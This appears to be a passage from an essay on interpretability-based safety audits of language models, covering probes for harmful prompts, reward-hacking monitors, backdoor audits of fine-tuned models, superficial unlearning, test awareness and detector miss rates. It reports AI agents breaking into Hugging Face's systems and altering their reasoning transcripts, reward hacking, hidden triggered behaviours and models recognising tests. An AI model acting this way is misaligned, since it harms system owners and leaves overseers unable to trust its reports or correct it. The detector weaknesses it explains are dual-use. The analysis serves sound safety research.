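Tests in a simulator have the same limitation. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a search for conditions under which TaxiNet strays more than 1.5 metres from the centre line. The program varied six parameters of the scene and then let the network steer a simulated plane for 30 seconds. The researchers had also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but removed it after experiments showed that it made almost no difference. When engineers later used Feature-Guided Analysis on a TaxiNet network, dark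 skid marks were among the conditions in which it often made large errors. The two teams may have tested different versions of the network, and one simulated mark doesn't represent every pattern of rubber on a runway. But after the tyre mark was removed, no number of simulated runs could have revealed a problem with skid marks.

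## Safety audits of language models that read internal features

Developers of language models also have to choose which conditions to test, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. They also can't rely entirely on what a model writes about its own reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Their report does not mention activations. The investigators found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

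Developers now read hidden features to flag harmful requests, to find out what fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) has changed, and to learn what a model represents but doesn't include in its output. How closely a feature must match a human concept depends on the use.

### Detectors for harmful text

A detector only has to separate harmful text from harmless text, including kinds of text not used to build it. The feature it reads must therefore be decodable and must generalise, but the model does not have to use that feature.

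Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words their outputs promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

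A neuron chosen by its description must also be selective, responding to what the description mentions and to little else. A trained classifier learns what to ignore from harmless examples, but nobody has adjusted the neuron in this way. Choosing neurons by description therefore looks most useful for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples to train a classifier.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two detectors of harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B. One was a linear probe on a layer's activations, and the other used only a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They expected the second to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector limited to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

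The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections. Some harmful prompts included text meant to bypass the model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something harmless, such as synonyms for its words. The test prompts used versions of both kinds that did not appear in training.

Smith and colleagues scored the detectors by the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single dictionary entry separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even on the training prompts. About 20 entries together did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

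Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, it would therefore rank about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. A test on familiar prompts would have revealed almost none of this loss.

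The dictionary did help clean the training data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences between the collections before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such patterns, and that adding autoencoders to other detectors did not consistently improve detection.

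Researchers disagree about what the DeepMind result shows about dictionaries. Samuel Marks of Anthropic argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. DeepMind's Neel Nanda replied that the large gap suggests a failure to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the dictionary missed it. Either way, a tester has no dictionary entry to rely on. Goodfire objects that most comparisons used clean labels and test data much like the training data, and so may underestimate dictionaries. The point about test data doesn't apply to the DeepMind experiment, which deliberately changed the test data.

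Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that its probes caught cases of reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for instance by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

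Part of the evidence that the signal represents cheating comes from the texts that activate it most, such as a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests. But a model can represent cheating without doing it, so the monitor also has to avoid flagging an agent that is only reading about cheating. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. At those rates, a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time, so judging a monitor requires knowing its false-alarm rate.

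### Searching for what fine-tuning added

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may want to know whether it has learned an undocumented behaviour. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. An auditor can use this comparison to find which neurons changed and then look up what they do, provided that the descriptions written for the original model still apply. In the models Shone and Dunlap studied, fine-tuning appeared to reuse neurons in their existing roles.

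The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) gives figures for a blind test of this method. The researchers used 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 introduced a hidden behaviour and ten served as clean controls. Some of the altered models stated false facts, and others gave hints about a secret word but never admitted to it. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received no information about the training. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools:

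| Auditor's tools | Share of 174 audits with the right finding |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| All of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Steering accounts for 21 of the 35 percentage points gained, and neuron readings for the other 14. In one case, a model had learned to bring up Israeli food only once the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts.

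Another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the findings against descriptions of the training, which a real audit would not have. Ten clean models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. An auditor that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about an 11% chance of clearing all ten.

A feature that reveals a hidden behaviour may not help to stop it. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues studied 16 models with backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They built a direction from the same six questions that Anthropic had used to build a probe for detecting backdoors. Steering the models along this direction switched the backdoors off no better than steering along random directions. Decodable information is enough to detect a behaviour, but auditors who want to repair the model also need evidence that the model uses that information.

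### Unlearning that passes its test

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it to forget, a process called unlearning. They often check the result with a multiple-choice exam such as WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 four-option questions about cybersecurity. If the model's accuracy falls to about 25%, no better than guessing, the developer may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

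Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than erase it. They removed the letters A to D from multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

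Choosing at random would put the right answer first for a quarter of the questions, so a model that does so for half of them could have learned the answers to a third and be choosing at random on the rest. This estimate is rough because the wording of some questions may reveal the answer. A model that had never learned the subject would be a better baseline than random choice.

Interventions support the same conclusion. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place. These neurons had more likely been blocking the answers than storing them, because in the companion study, removing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

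With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's activations in a common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. After the same correction for guessing, the share of answers the models knew rose from 9–29% to 63–79%.

The methods seem to hide answers in two main ways. With some, including those that looked most successful on the exam, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the model's computation. With others, the model forms the answer partway through the network, and later layers suppress it just before the output. In the second group, training had strengthened some neurons that are active on all text, typically by 3 to 50 times.

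The exam correctly showed that the models no longer chose the right letter, but it was a mistake to infer that they had lost the knowledge. More questions in the same format, however many, would not have exposed that mistake.

Better tests of the output, such as comparing answer probabilities, could have revealed the problem. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost. They then tested the models on others that no one could infer from the first set, and accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The neuron experiments add an explanation of how the models suppress the answers.

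The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still have it in a form that neither test detects. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that pieces of knowledge in a model are entangled, which makes it hard to predict what else unlearning will change. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel is a small example. Blocking answers can still be worthwhile when people can use a model only through the developer's service, but it gives much less protection once the weights are public and anyone can retrain them.

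### What a model represents but does not write

Audits before release, which developers summarise in reports called system cards, now sometimes include descriptions of a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6. One language model receives an activation list h and writes a short text about it. A second model receives only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original list. Training adjusts both models to reduce

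‖h − ĥ‖²

The text therefore has to carry as much information about h as possible. In the versions the researchers tested, the restored lists accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring word fragments.

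Researchers tested one description of a model's activations by editing it. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it normally rhymes with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break already mentions a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

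That is evidence that the model uses the representation when it chooses the rhyme. But steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, perhaps because the plan was spread over several word fragments or because another layer mattered more.

During the audit, the descriptions helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, they suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Because these examples confirmed the lead independently, the audit did not have to rely on the descriptions being accurate.

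The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention one. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Descriptions that suggested a test appeared more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

An auditor needs a feature that responds specifically to the model's belief that it is in a test before concluding that the model holds that belief. A feature that responded only to artificial-looking prompts would pass both checks, since realistic wording would weaken its response too. Interventions can help, because changing the belief should change behaviour that depends on it even when the prompt stays the same.

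The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. All of the benchmark's problems are tests. On the other 74%, the model may have mistaken the problem for ordinary work, or the method may have missed the model's awareness. The 26% figure doesn't show how often each happened. The commentary also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would make the method less useful for audits.

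### Two laboratories change course

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of more than one experiment. Other groups had reported disappointing results in detection, unlearning and steering, and the few successes were often in unusual or artificial settings. The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described a broader change at DeepMind, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and judges its methods by measured results. Henry quotes the team's assessment that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments. The Hugging Face incident involved this kind of behaviour.

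Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, described in Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted actions.

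Safety audits read internal features partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither programme now relies mainly on the claim that every relevant concept has a known feature. Marks recalls that many researchers had hoped autoencoders would lead to "enumerative safety", which would require an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. Marks doubts that so much detail would add much value, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should already be useful. The audits of fine-tuned models support this, because neuron readings helped without a complete account of any model.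 However, an incomplete account is much better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

### When a detector stays silent

How much a clean report is worth depends on how often the detector misses the thing it looks for. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If *m* is the auditor's miss rate, the chance that a model with a clean report has a hidden behaviour is

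0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9)

The first two rows below use the miss rates from the blind audits, and the third a hypothetical behaviour that the auditor's tools hardly ever detect:

| Situation | Miss rate | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with neuron readings | 25% | 2.7% |
| Auditor with outputs only | 60% | 6.3% |
| Behaviour the tools hardly detect | 90% | 9.1% |

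In the last case, the clean report barely changes the original estimate of 10%. The 25% rate comes from behaviours that people deliberately trained into models, mostly with publicly available adapters. A behaviour that arose by accident could be easier or harder to find, and the clean report would not show which.

Large test sets can give false confidence about new kinds of input. DeepMind's experiment included 3,850 unfamiliar prompts, but only two of the techniques for getting around safeguards were new. A detector that failed on half of all such techniques would still have a 25% chance of working on both of two picked at random. Testing thousands more prompts that use the same two techniques would measure the miss rate for those techniques more precisely, but would provide almost no information about any other technique.

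A detector with a good ranking score can still have a high miss rate. Suppose familiar harmful prompts score between 0.8 and 1 and harmless ones score below 0.2, so the developer sets the alarm threshold at 0.5. If a new kind of harmful prompt scores between 0.3 and 0.4, it still ranks above every harmless prompt. The ranking score is a perfect 1, but the alarm misses every prompt of the new kind.

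Success in detecting one concept is also a poor guide to success with another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained detectors to identify whether a model treats a question as answerable, then tested them on four other datasets. Linear probes beat dictionary entries on familiar data, but both varied widely in performance on the new datasets. The near-perfect probe for harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a probe for deception or test awareness would work as well on unfamiliar inputs.

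A developer can estimate how often a detector will miss an unfamiliar kind of harmful request by leaving one kind out of training, setting the alarm threshold on the remaining data, and counting the misses on the kind left out. Repeating this for each kind gives a range of miss rates. If nine kinds have a miss rate of 1% and the tenth has one of 60%, the average is about 7%, although the detector misses most requests of the tenth kind. These rates cover only the kinds of request that somebody has already thought to collect, so the miss rate for other kinds could be higher than any of them.
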